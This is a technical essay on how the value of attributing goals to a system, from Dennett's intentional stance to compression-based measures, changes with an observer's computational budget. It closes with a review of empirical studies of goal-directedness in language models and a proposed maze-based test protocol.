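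Finally, all frames in physics predict a collision between two cars equally well, whereas some observers predict a system much better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice of frame, which would make the choice less arbitrary than they claim. But if only accuracy mattered, the best observer would have unlimited computation, and attributing a goal to the system can't give that observer more accurate predictions than the causal states do.

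*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining them, and that this is good evidence that they really are agents. This argument faces the same difficulty. An engineer with a laptop can need to treat a system as an agent in order to explain it, even if someone who could simulate the whole system would not. The argument works only if there is a reason to give the engineer's position special weight, or if ascribing agency still has some advantage for observers with more computation.

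## What happens as the observer's compute grows

Dennett's 1981 essay discusses an extreme case of observers with more computation, credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who find people as simple as clever engineers find thermostats. By treating Wall Street as a mass of particles, they can calculate days in advance which ink marks will report the closing Dow Jones average, without ever attributing a belief or a desire to anyone. If a believer is a system that observers can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and the Martians have no use for that method, then it seems that people are believers only relative to observers with human intellectual limits.

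### The Martians and the stockbroker

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't realise that these movements are interchangeable have not understood the market, just as someone who doesn't realise that many different devices can serve as a spark plug has not understood the engine.

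Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. The Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone and learns that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will avoid a collision by braking at a junction five miles away. The Earthling's success would look like magic to an observer who had no concept of belief or desire. Dennett admits that the story is flawed, because a Martian who bets against an Earthling is already treating one human being as a believer.

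The Martians no longer need goals to make predictions, but the pattern is still there, because Dennett's later criterion of compression doesn't depend on who is looking. They could also find the pattern, and their computing power makes them better placed than anyone to do so. They could simulate the stockbroker's call a million times with different fingers and voices, see that the order goes through each time, and write down the shorter rule.

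Different causes can lead to the same outcome without a goal being involved. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. A Martian who calculated only individual paths would miss this regularity too, but describing it doesn't require attributing a desire to the marble. Dennett's reply supports the claim about people only if the description in terms of goals does better than other short descriptions.

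The Martians also have complete physical data, which computation can't provide. An Earthling with unlimited computing power who had only heard the telephone call couldn't work out whether a lorry was about to block the road. The caller's evident intention to come home might still be the best basis for a prediction. Increasing an observer's computational budget without adding data is therefore a much smaller change than replacing an Earthling with a Martian.

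Philosophers who have developed Dennett's idea emphasise different savings. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, describes Dennett's patterns as computational, because processing information about a system takes much less computation with a high-level description than with a detailed one. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, start from Kolmogorov complexity, which sets no limit on running time. They want to count a pattern as real only if ignoring it would leave the description of the world incomplete.

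On Ladyman's account, knowing a system's goal saves every observer the same number of computational steps, but the saving matters less to an observer with more compute. A criterion based on Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the observer's speed, but it can depend on the observer's data. Suñé and Martínez use the conditional complexity K(S|T), the length of the shortest program that outputs S when given T. Suppose S is a day's trades. If T is the complete physical state of the world that morning and physics is deterministic, a program can calculate the trades from T, and knowing the brokers' goals would hardly shorten it. Knowing their goals might shorten the program considerably if T is only the previous day's prices.

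### The interpreter argument

A goal-based model can also lose most of its advantage in description length if computation is free and the observer counts only code length. Such a model passes a utility function and a description of the environment to a planner, which predicts the actions.

Now put the planner into an ordinary program that reads the utility function and the environment as data. For any history, the program calculates what the planner would do and outputs a probability for each possible next action. It maps inputs to outputs, so it is a mechanistic model, and its predictions are identical to those of the goal-based model. If the planner takes *c* bits to write down, the best mechanistic code is at most *c* bits longer than the best goal-based one:

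**B ≤ G + c, so the advantage B − G ≤ c**

*c* is the same for every system and record length. Orseau and colleagues call such a program an "interpreter" for agents. They note that a prior over all programs already includes the interpreter if the prior ignores computation time.

The constant can still be large. If the interpreter takes 400 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can reach 2^400 to 1, or about 10^120 to 1. The largest advantage for an agent in the gridworld experiment was 34 nats, or 49 bits, so a bound of this size wouldn't exclude any of the results there. But the bound prevents the advantage from growing indefinitely as the record gets longer. Over a million moves, an advantage of 400 bits averages 0.0004 bits per move.

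The vacuity problem gives a bound in the opposite direction. A contrived utility function can turn any deterministic mechanistic model into a goal-based one with only a short wrapper, so the goal-based code is at most a constant longer than the mechanistic code. If the observer has unlimited compute and accepts any goal, the two code lengths therefore differ by at most a constant for any system. This supports the suspicion in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that bounded rationality is what makes some attributions of goals more fruitful than others.

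The interpreter argument requires a computable planner and a baseline that includes the interpreter. It therefore fails for an ideal agent such as AIXI, which is not computable. If the observer allows only lookup tables in the baseline, or only devices that react to the cell in front of them, a goal's advantage can grow with the size of the problem.

### When planning is free

Penalizing running time weakens the bound because the interpreter has to do the planning. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, a planner that runs for 2^60 steps adds 60 bits to the interpreter's penalty. Orseau and colleagues suggest a penalty of this kind when they propose a speed prior for devices.

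They then point out a problem with penalizing only the devices. In their formalism, a device is penalized for every step of its program, but an agent incurs no penalty for using the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of each action from the values of later ones. If an observer can avoid the penalty by redescribing any device as an agent, everything may look like an agent.

Take a device whose program is 100 bits long, and suppose that wrapping it in a utility function adds 20 bits. Schmidhuber's speed prior counts length twice and adds one bit for each doubling of the running time. These invented figures give the following costs in bits:

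| Running time of the device | As a device | As an agent with free planning | As an agent after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 steps | 210 | 120 | 240 |
| 2^50 steps | 250 | 120 | 240 |

Without a correction, the agent hypothesis is favored by 90 bits for the fast device and 130 for the slow one, although neither has anything resembling a goal. Orseau and colleagues propose giving a utility function of length ℓ a prior weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, which doubles the agent's length penalty. The fast device is then classified as a device, but the slow one is still classified as an agent, by 10 bits, because the correction matches the double penalty for length but doesn't account for computation time.

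A more direct remedy is to penalize both hypotheses for time at the same rate. To evaluate the contrived utility function, the observer has to run the device inside it, so the agent hypothesis's total rises to at least 250 bits for the fast device and 290 for the slow one. The device hypothesis's total is then at least 40 bits lower in both cases, twice the length of the wrapper.

### A maze with 10,000 cells

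The interpreter argument suggests that a goal becomes less useful to an observer as the observer's compute grows, while the chess and courier examples suggest that the observer needs some compute to use a goal at all. Both can be true of the same system. For example, suppose a robot moves through a maze with 10,000 cells and exactly one route from each cell to a goal, and it always takes that route. An observer with a map of the maze wants to encode the robot's move in every cell.

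A table giving the correct move for each of 10,000 cells takes 20,000 bits, because there are four possible moves and each takes two bits to store. Naming the goal takes 14 bits, enough to pick out one of the 10,000 cells. A 400-bit search program starts at the goal and works outwards, finding the correct move for each cell it reaches. The observer has to store the moves for any cells the search doesn't reach, at two bits each. This assumes that nobody can compress the table without searching.

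An observer who can search half the maze needs 400 + 14 + 10,000 = 10,414 bits, and one who can search all of it needs 414. An observer who can't search has no use for the goal and needs the full 20,000. The goal's advantage depends on what each side of the comparison may do:

| Comparison | No search | Half the maze | Whole maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and search program against a fixed table | 0 | 9,586 | 19,586 |
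| Only the goal-based model plans for free | 19,986 | 10,400 | 400 |
| Both search, but only the mechanistic model pays for the program's length | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Both search and both pay for the program's length | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline is a fixed table, the goal-based model's advantage grows with the observer's budget because only the goal-based model benefits from the extra computation. A comparison with random choice is similar, since that baseline doesn't improve with more computation either.

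If planning doesn't count against the observer's compute budget, the goal-based model needs only the 14 bits that name the goal, whatever the budget. The budget then limits only the mechanistic model, which needs fewer bits as it searches more of the maze. As the budget grows, the goal-based model's advantage falls from 19,986 bits to 400. The remaining 400 bits are the length of the search program, which acts as the interpreter here.

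If both models may search equally far, the goal-based model's advantage never exceeds 400 bits. The advantage disappears if both must also include the search program, because the mechanistic model can then copy the goal-based one exactly.

The robot and the maze don't change, so we can't say whether the robot looks more goal-directed to an observer with more computing power until the observer specifies the baseline and decides which model's compute budget includes planning.

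The assumption about the table overstates the goal's advantage. A 10,000-cell maze with exactly one route between any two cells has 9,999 openings, so its cells have two open sides on average. An observer who looked only at the walls of the current cell could encode the moves in about 10,000 bits or fewer. With a table of exactly 10,000 bits, the goal's advantage would still rise with the budget, from 0 to 4,586 to 9,586 bits, but it would end up about half as large.

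### Two falling lengths and their difference

As with the total code length of Finzi and colleagues, extra computation can shorten the goal-based code and the baseline code but never lengthen either, because it only adds models to choose from. This holds as long as the rest of each definition stays fixed. For a larger budget T′ and a smaller one T, the change in the advantage is

**[G(T) − G(T′)] − [B(T) − B(T′)]**

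Neither bracket can be negative. The advantage rises if the extra computation shortens the goal-based code more than it shortens the baseline, and falls if it shortens the baseline more.

Both can happen to one system at different budgets. Suppose an observer has the starting grid for the chess player in the Game of Life and wants to encode its next 1,000 moves. With 30 legal moves to choose from each time, guessing takes about 4,900 bits. A 500-bit program that looks for good moves reduces the choice to three, in line with Dennett's remark that the intentional stance usually eliminates ninety per cent of legal moves, and brings the total to about 2,100 bits. A 100-bit program that applies Conway's rule and reads the moves off the grid predicts all of them perfectly, but needs about 10^21 updates if each move takes 10^18. Apart from Dennett's estimates, the numbers are invented:

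| What the observer can compute | Baseline | Goal-based model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither good moves nor the grid | 4,900 | 4,900 | 0 |
| Good moves only | 4,900 | 2,100 | 2,800 |
| Good moves and every cell of the grid | 100 | 2,100 | −2,000 |

The Martians are in the last row. The goal-based model could become more accurate by copying the chess program's search, but it could at best match the grid simulation, just as no model can predict a process better than the process's causal states do.

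Finzi and colleagues observed a similar turning point in an experiment on structure that involved no goals. They trained neural networks to predict a row of cells many steps ahead under rule 54, a cellular automaton rule from their earlier tests. One type predicted the final row directly, while the other, a looped model, generated the intermediate rows in turn. At small budgets the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose with the compute available. Finzi and colleagues attribute this rise to the model learning more about the moving shapes that the rule produces and how they collide.

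Above a certain compute budget, the looped model became better, and the total code length and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the network had learned to apply the rule step by step. The observer with less compute therefore needed a longer and more complex model.

Finzi and colleagues consider this case uncommon, because the observer had enough compute to run the simple simulation. For natural data and realistic budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. Nobody can simulate a stockbroker particle by particle, so the high-compute end of the curve may matter little in practice when the system being observed is a person. It matters more for a neural network, because an observer who has the weights can run a copy with about as much computation as the original.

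### Behaviour hidden by a cipher

An observer with too little compute can miss a goal completely. In the 1991 paper, Dennett compares an observer of the Life grid to a cryptographer looking at new ciphertext, since both may see a lot of order once they find the right interpretation. An observer who sees only the encrypted orders of a trading program is in almost the same position as the cryptographer. As with the output of a pseudorandom generator, no model that the observer has time to run predicts the messages noticeably better than chance. The goal-based and mechanistic codes are both about as long as the messages, so the goal-based code has almost no advantage. If the observer can break the cipher, the orders become readable, and the goal of making a profit may help to predict them.

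The advantage therefore stays flat over a wide range of budgets and then jumps. Finzi and colleagues measured how fast such a threshold can rise. They gave a network a row of 32 cells with the first *h* cells missing and trained it to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. The network's loss eventually approached *h* bits, one for each missing cell, but the computation required grew exponentially with *h*. That would fit a strategy of trying all 2^*h* possibilities and discarding those that the later cells contradict. If each extra missing cell doubles the computation, ten more multiply it by about a thousand.

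With real ciphers, finding the key is usually harder than using it. A model of a single record can have the key built in, as it can a generator's seed, so the advantage can be high even at a small running budget. The threshold appears if the trading program uses a new random key for each record, so that no stored key helps, or if the observer's budget must also include the compute needed to find the key. An informant who reveals the key can then raise the advantage as much as an enormous increase in computing power would.

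### Prices instead of budgets

Kosoy's measure has no observer, but it penalizes computation, and a large penalty has much the same effect as a small budget. Kosoy claims that raising the penalties can lower a policy's score by no more than a constant. Informally, an agent that counts as very intelligent when the penalties are small still counts as very intelligent when they are large.

A perfectly goal-directed policy has an infinite score because no finite machine can achieve as much expected utility. Kosoy also thinks, though more tentatively, that a policy that is perfect at low prices is perfect at higher ones. Prices matter even for these policies because they affect how much weight the default prior gives to each environment. If only one resource has a price, the lowest price at which a policy is perfect could serve as a measure of intelligence. Kosoy notes that the default prior has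 the same mathematical form as the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution in physics, with prices as the thermodynamic parameters, and wonders whether this lowest price might resemble the point of a phase transition.

The maze shows why a higher price can raise the score. Suppose the map is given, checking for the goal is free, and searching takes one step per cell, so a full search involves about 13.3 doublings. At a price of *p* bits per doubling, the simplest policy that always reaches the goal has a complexity of 414 + 13.3*p* or 20,000, whichever is smaller. Subtracting the 14 bits for the goal gives the score:

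| Price per doubling | Simplest policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Search, 414 | 400 |
| 1 | Search, 427 | 413 |
| 1,000 | Search, about 13,700 | about 13,700 |
| 1,500 | Table, 20,000 | 19,986 |

The scores of 400 and 19,986 are also the two ends of the comparison with free planning. In both cases, the calculation subtracts only the description of the goal from the simplest way of producing the behaviour. The advantage over a fixed table changes in the opposite direction, because the observer must do the planning there, and more compute makes the goal easier to use.

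Kosoy does not prove the claim about constants, which may need further conditions. Suppose that checking whether an agent has achieved its goal takes 2^60 steps, while the simplest good policy is a stored list of moves that takes almost no time to use. Raising the penalty from one bit per doubling of running time to two adds 60 bits to the complexity of the goal and hardly anything to that of the policy, so the score for this goal falls by about 60. The definition uses the best goal, and another goal might score higher, so this is not a counterexample. But it suggests that a proof would have to deal with goals harder to check than to achieve.

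A penalty on compute also selects different models than a budget does. An observer with a budget of 5,000 cells searches half the maze and saves 9,586 bits. An observer who instead faces a penalty for each doubling of compute never stops at half the maze. Searching half takes 12.3 doublings and searching all of it takes 13.3, so the last doubling saves another 10,000 bits. When the penalty is below about 1,470 bits per doubling, the best choice is to search the whole maze, and when it is higher, the best choice is the table. Varying the penalty therefore misses part of the curve that varying the budget reveals.

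### Summarising the curve

The simplest summary is the advantage at one budget. This is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether thinking about goals will help on a particular computer, but it can be misleading when comparing systems. Suppose a second robot lives in a maze of 1,000 cells, where the table takes 2,000 bits, the goal 10 and the search program 400. These are the advantages over a fixed table:

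| Cells the observer can search | Small maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,590 | 1,586 |
| 10,000 | 1,590 | 19,586 |

With a budget of 1,000 cells, the robot in the small maze scores slightly higher than the robot in the large maze. With a budget of 10,000 cells, the robot in the large maze scores twelve times as high as the other. Reporting only the scores at the smaller budget would hide almost all of the difference between them.

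A whole curve shows such reversals, and whether a low score comes from a weak goal or from an observer who can't yet use the goal. But curves for different systems can cross, and ranking those systems then requires deciding which budgets matter. The curves are also comparable only if they use the same baseline and the same rule about whose budget the planning compute counts against, since the maze alone produced one curve that rises, one that falls and one that stays at zero.

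The budget at which the advantage peaks is harder to interpret. For the maze robot and a fixed table, the advantage peaks when the observer can search the whole maze, so that budget mostly reflects the size of the maze. With free planning, the advantage peaks at a budget of zero, and we learn nothing about the robot from it. The peak budget also doesn't measure how large the advantage is, since two systems could peak at the same budget even if a goal saves 10 bits for one and 10,000 for the other.

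For a system like the chess player, the range of budgets over which the goal helps may be a more useful summary. The range starts at the budget where the observer can plan well enough to use the goal and ends at the budget where simulation makes the goal unnecessary. If finding sensible moves took 10^9 steps per move and simulating the grid took 10^18, the goal would help over a billionfold range. For a simple thermostat, the two methods take about the same amount of computation, so the range is very narrow. The ratio between the two budgets expresses the computational saving that Ladyman describes, and Martians could calculate it even though they would never need the saving. Establishing the ratio would require showing that no much faster mechanistic method exists. This is usually very difficult to prove, so in practice the ratio compares only the fastest known methods.

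## Whether the advantage can be estimated from data

To draw such a curve for a real system, an observer has to estimate code lengths that were assumed in the earlier examples. The observer usually has a record of what the system did and, if it is a robot or a language model, may also be able to run it again.

The record needs to cover varied conditions. If a warehouse robot has only ever driven to a loading bay at the north end, "go to the loading bay" and "go north" predict the same moves, and a mechanism that steers by compass would also make them. The observer also needs a set of candidate goals, chosen before looking at the record, because an unlimited set always contains one that fits. Finally, the observer needs a baseline with the same budget as the goal-based model. If the goal-based model trains for twice as long, the extra training may account for its whole advantage.

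### What replaces Kolmogorov complexity

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, because it would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that never stop. But an ordinary compressor gives an upper bound. If it shrinks the record to 5,000 bits, the complexity is at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the decompressor.

Lower bounds on complexity are much harder to get. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has a limit L, and the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So for a longer record, nobody can rule out a surprisingly short program that produces it.

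Since an exhaustive search takes far too long even with a time limit, Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and search among them by training. Counting the bits in a trained network's weights would greatly overstate how much it has learned. A network with 100 million 32-bit weights takes up 3.2 billion bits, even if it has trained on only ten games of chess. Finzi and colleagues encode the training process instead, since anyone who repeats it exactly gets the same weights.

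### The area under the loss curve

The simpler of the two methods is prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token of the data using the network's prediction, and both sides then train their networks on that token. They repeat this for each remaining token. At the end, the receiver has the data and an exact copy of the trained network. The number of bits sent is the sum of the losses, which is the area under the training curve.

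That total covers both the data and the network. To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits that the final network would need for the same data:

**model length ≈ Σ (loss just before training on a token − final network's loss on that token)**

On a graph this is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Suppose two networks learn to predict 4,000 moves by a robot with four options at each step, and only one of them receives the robot's destination. These are invented losses in bits per move:

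| Moves | Without the destination | With the destination |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Second 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Third 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Fourth 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Total bits | 5,200 | 4,100 |

If the final losses are 1.0 and 0.7, the estimated model lengths are 1,200 and 1,300 bits. The network with the destination has learned 100 bits more, but its better predictions save more than that. For a robot that moves at random, both curves would stay at 2 bits and both model lengths would be zero.

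The advantage on this record can be estimated from the two totals alone, as 5,200 − 4,100 = 1,100 bits. Each total is a valid code length for the moves and includes the bits spent while the network was still learning. Splitting each total into bits for the model and bits for the prediction errors shows whether the saving comes from a shorter model or from better predictions.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the split is not rigorous. First, it relies on an identity for exact Kolmogorov complexity, in which the complexity of the model equals that of the data and model together minus that of the data given the model. The measured code lengths are only upper bounds on the last two quantities, so their difference may be too high or too low. Second, even if the estimated length is right, a program of that length might not run within the time limit.

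### A teacher and a student

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network trains only on samples it has generated. At each step the student generates a numbered series of samples. The encoder picks one and records its number, using a rule that makes the chosen samples follow the teacher's distribution. A receiver with the same starting student and the same random seed can regenerate the chosen samples and repeat the training without the teacher.

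The average message takes roughly D(teacher ‖ student) bits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. If the teacher assigns probability 0.8 to a robot turning left and the student assigns 0.5, the divergence is 0.28 bits, while prequential coding would use 1 bit for the turn. Once the student also assigns 0.8, the divergence is zero, but prequential coding still uses 0.72 bits on average. The teacher-student code does not need these bits because it does not record the particular turns the robot made. Each message also has a small overhead, which becomes negligible when a sample is a batch of about a million tokens.

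Encoding a student this way would be impractically slow, because the number of proposals grows exponentially with the divergence. To measure the length, an observer only has to draw samples from the teacher, train the student on them and add up the divergences. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training and twice the memory. Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower in practice, because the teacher has to generate samples throughout the run.

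The result is a code for the student, so an observer must combine it with the student's prediction loss, even if the teacher predicts better. The code also includes everything the student learned and later forgot, so it can only grow during training.

### How far apart the estimates are

Finzi and colleagues compared the two estimates of model length on four groups of data: cellular automata, easy and hard tasks in which the network has to infer hidden information, and natural data such as text and images. The loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the teacher-student estimate, but the two correlated well, especially within a group. Finzi and colleagues warn that this correlation might not hold elsewhere, and they recommend the loss curve for rough rankings and the teacher-student code for accurate values. Estimating an advantage in bits requires accurate values, not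 only a good ranking.

Qiu and colleagues tested networks with 100 million parameters on two collections of web text and one of small images, using two billion tokens from each. The teacher-student code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the full prequential code. The full code was longer than the uncompressed weights, which makes it useless as a measure of the model. The area above the final loss was also much larger than the teacher-student code length.

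The methods can give different results about which data contain structure. In a test with five billion tokens per source, the teacher-student code measured little learnable structure in random strings or simple repetition, more in images and the most in text. The full prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because it mostly measured how unpredictable they were.

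Finzi and colleagues found that learnable structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in the natural data they measured. For the images, more than 99 per cent of the information was random. If a goal saves 1,000 bits in a record of a million bits, an error of 0.1 per cent in either predictor's total is as large as the saving. Comparing both predictors on the same moves helps because much of the random part cancels out.

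### Finding the best model for each budget

A single training run gives the code length of one network, and another size of network might do better with the same computation. An observer with a budget of 8 × 10^17 operations and a billion tokens to encode could train any of these, at the training and encoding costs given earlier:

| Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.3 billion |
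| 100 million | 1 billion |
| 200 million | 330 million |

Finzi and colleagues train networks of various widths and depths and track each one's total code length during training. The shortest code found at each level of compute is the estimate for that budget. With a limited number of runs, these estimates form a jagged curve. They smooth it by drawing the lower convex hull, the highest curve that bends only one way and lies on or below every point, and then keep one point from each run. Without this step, epiplexity appears to rise and fall as different networks come to have the shortest code.

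To estimate an advantage curve, the observer has to do the whole search twice, once with the goal and once without it. The best network size may differ between the two, since a network that receives a destination may use its capacity to plan routes. Using one size for both would take less compute but could bias the comparison in either direction.

### The guarantee for V-information

V-information leaves out the length of the model, which makes estimation easier. Suppose N independent samples come from one fixed distribution, and every predictor in the family V gives log-probabilities between −B and B. The estimate is the difference between the lowest losses on the sample, with and without the extra input. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

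**error ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)**

R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs. A family that matches random signs well can also fit patterns that appear in a sample only by chance. For many families R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but for a very flexible family it can be large.

The limit B means that an observer cannot give any move a probability of zero. The observer could satisfy it by giving every move a probability of at least 1 per cent, so that B is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. With 10,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 0.25 nats, which is more than the 0.19 nats that the goal of cheese saved for the 0.8 mouse. Reducing the term to 0.05 nats takes about 250,000 samples. Successive moves on one journey are not independent, so the observer may have to count journeys instead of moves.

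An ordinary test on new data is much more precise, but its result applies only to the predictors tested. If an observer fixes two predictors of the mouse in advance and compares them on 10,000 new trials, the standard error is about 0.006 nats. The theorem covers the best predictors in the family, which training may fail to find.

Most estimates of Shannon's mutual information lack even a loose guarantee. Xu and colleagues point out that one popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. The variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. V-information avoids these problems because the observer specifies which predictors are allowed.

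### Classifiers for goal-directed networks

In 2024 Xu and Rivera trained two versions of their classifier, which distinguishes optimal policies from random ones, on policies from 10,000 random decision problems. One version was a logistic regression and the other was a small three-layer neural network, which was not significantly better. Combining several features of a policy, such as how many states it could reach, added only one to four percentage points.

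Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. They trained some copies on errors at every token and others on errors at one random token per text. They treated the single-token training as an analogue of a sparse reward, which they expected to encourage far-sighted behaviour. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their internal activations. On models fine-tuned with a second set of maths problems, the classifier rated single-token training as the most sparse, followed by training on ten tokens and then training on every token.

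This shows that the training method has a detectable effect, but it is weak evidence about goals, because a model that learns from fewer tokens need not plan further ahead or pursue outcomes more strongly. Rajcic and Søgaard objected in 2025 that different systems may implement the same goal in very different ways, so a classifier trained on some may fail on others. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They proposed studying behaviour in realistic simulations under varying constraints instead of trying to detect goals directly. Other studies in 2025 and 2026 used controlled tasks that let researchers vary the constraints.

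### Whether language models use their abilities

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and distracting text. Each model had 30 runs per task with three, four and five blocks.

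They also gave the model each part of the task separately to find out what it could do. For the tall tower, they asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random choice gives an average tower of 15 cm, the simulated agent 17.5 cm and the real model 17 cm. The model then gains 2 cm over random choice, out of the 2.5 cm that its abilities allow, and scores 0.8.

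Most models performed below their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that the readings were noisy and that it should probably repeat them, but it then built its towers after measuring each block only once. An observer who assumed that the model was using its full ability would have predicted several more measurements.

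Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps in one conversation, so long conversations were not the main cause of the shortfall.

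The scores depend on the assumptions that a model understands how the parts fit together and that the separate parts require less motivation than the whole. The tests also cover only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewards short answers may stop measuring early because it is pursuing a different goal. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the results provide little evidence about current ones.

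### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in grids that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from no inner walls to a full maze. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids. It chose fewer optimal moves on grids that were larger or had more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is good evidence against explaining its moves by something like a preference for one corner.

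When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected it and always succeeded. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. They suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. If every key in the test had been useful, an observer could not have distinguished this tendency to seek keys from pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

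They also trained small networks (probes) to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. For 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39 per cent of the squares correctly and a two-layer network 76 per cent. Both probes used the same activations, so the gain came from a more capable observer, much as V-information depends on the predictive family. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. Many failures may therefore be due more to an inaccurate internal representation of the grid than to weak goal-directedness.

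Other probes predicted the model's next moves. After the model had finished reasoning, a one-layer probe got the next move right 51 per cent of the time and a two-layer probe 66 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. A four-layer probe did not do consistently better. If the probes had been solving the maze themselves, the largest should have done best, so Arghal and colleagues took this as evidence that the plan was already in the activations.

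None of these studies measures how the advantage of knowing a goal changes with the observer's compute:

| Study | Compares predictions with and without a goal | Varies the observer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Rivera | No | Only two kinds of classifier |
| Everitt and colleagues | No | No |
| Arghal and colleagues | No | Only the size of the probes |
| Finzi and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | No | Through model size and length of training |

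### A proposed test

The following protocol is a proposal that combines these methods.

1. Build a large number of mazes with 16 marked destinations each. Before every run, draw one destination at random and give it to the system.
2. Record three systems whose workings are known: one that moves at random, one that reacts to the nearest wall and ignores the destination, and one that plans the shortest route.
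3. For each system, train pairs of networks to predict its moves from the map and the moves so far. One network in each pair also receives the true destination, and the other receives a destination from an unrelated run, so that both have inputs of the same size.
4. Repeat this at five or more compute levels, each ten times the last, and search for the best network separately on each side. Count training and prediction towards the budget, and report the computation spent on the search.
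5. On new mazes, measure the loss of both networks on the same runs. Add the model lengths from the teacher-student code, and plot the difference in bits against compute, with the spread over several repetitions.

If the method works, the savings in log loss per run should look like this:

| System | Little compute | Moderate compute | Very large compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
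| Reactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 0 | Up to the whole route | At most 4 bits |

The limit is 4 bits because that is the information needed to name one of 16 destinations. As with the courier robot, only an observer with limited computation can save more, so a saving above 4 bits would be direct evidence that the advantage depends on compute. If the planning system shows no saving at any level, the networks probably did not learn to read the map.

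An observer should test a system whose workings are unknown, such as a language model, only after these controls give the expected results. The observer can reuse the same mazes and compute levels. An extra pair of networks could receive a different 4-bit hint, such as the system's first two moves, to check whether a destination helps more than another hint of the same length.

### How the estimate can go wrong

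The measured difference can be larger or smaller than the true advantage, so it is not a bound on it. Suppose the shortest codes within the budget are 1,000 bits without the goal and 900 bits with it, which makes the true advantage 100 bits. If training finds codes of 1,300 and 950 bits, the estimate is 350 bits. If it finds codes of 1,050 and 1,200 bits, the estimate is −150 bits, and the goal appears to make the code longer. More training can make the estimate less accurate when it shortens only one of the two codes.

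The problem can be partly solved for systems built for the test, because the observer can calculate the Shannon entropy of their moves, and no predictor can have a lower average loss than that. For the planning system, suppose the networks lose 20 bits per run without the destination and 1 bit with it. If each destination has its own route, the entropy is 4 bits without the destination and 0 with it. Ignoring model length, the true advantage is then at least 4 − 1 = 3 bits and at most 20 − 0 = 20 bits. The range is wide because it is difficult to prove that no other predictor within the budget loses less than 20 bits. For a natural system, the entropy is usually unknown as well.

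The architecture can also favour one observer, as when a network with a built-in route search helps an observer who knows the destination more than one who does not. Network size also affects the estimate, because Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same loss with shorter codes. Finzi and colleagues think that such errors rarely change the order of data sets when the gap between them is large. The errors could reverse a small advantage, so whoever estimates it should try several architectures and keep the shortest code for each observer.

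A goal label can leak information about the behaviour it is meant to predict, most easily when someone writes it down afterwards. For example, if a walker chooses each of ten steps left or right by tossing a coin, its moves contain 10 bits. Labelling each run with the place where the walker ended up saves 2.7 of those bits, although the walker has no goal. The proposed test prevents this by drawing destinations before the run. For an animal or a deployed AI system, the observer has to take the candidate goal from earlier behaviour or from instructions, and test it on later runs. Labelling the random walker's runs in the same way would show how much of the saving comes from leakage.

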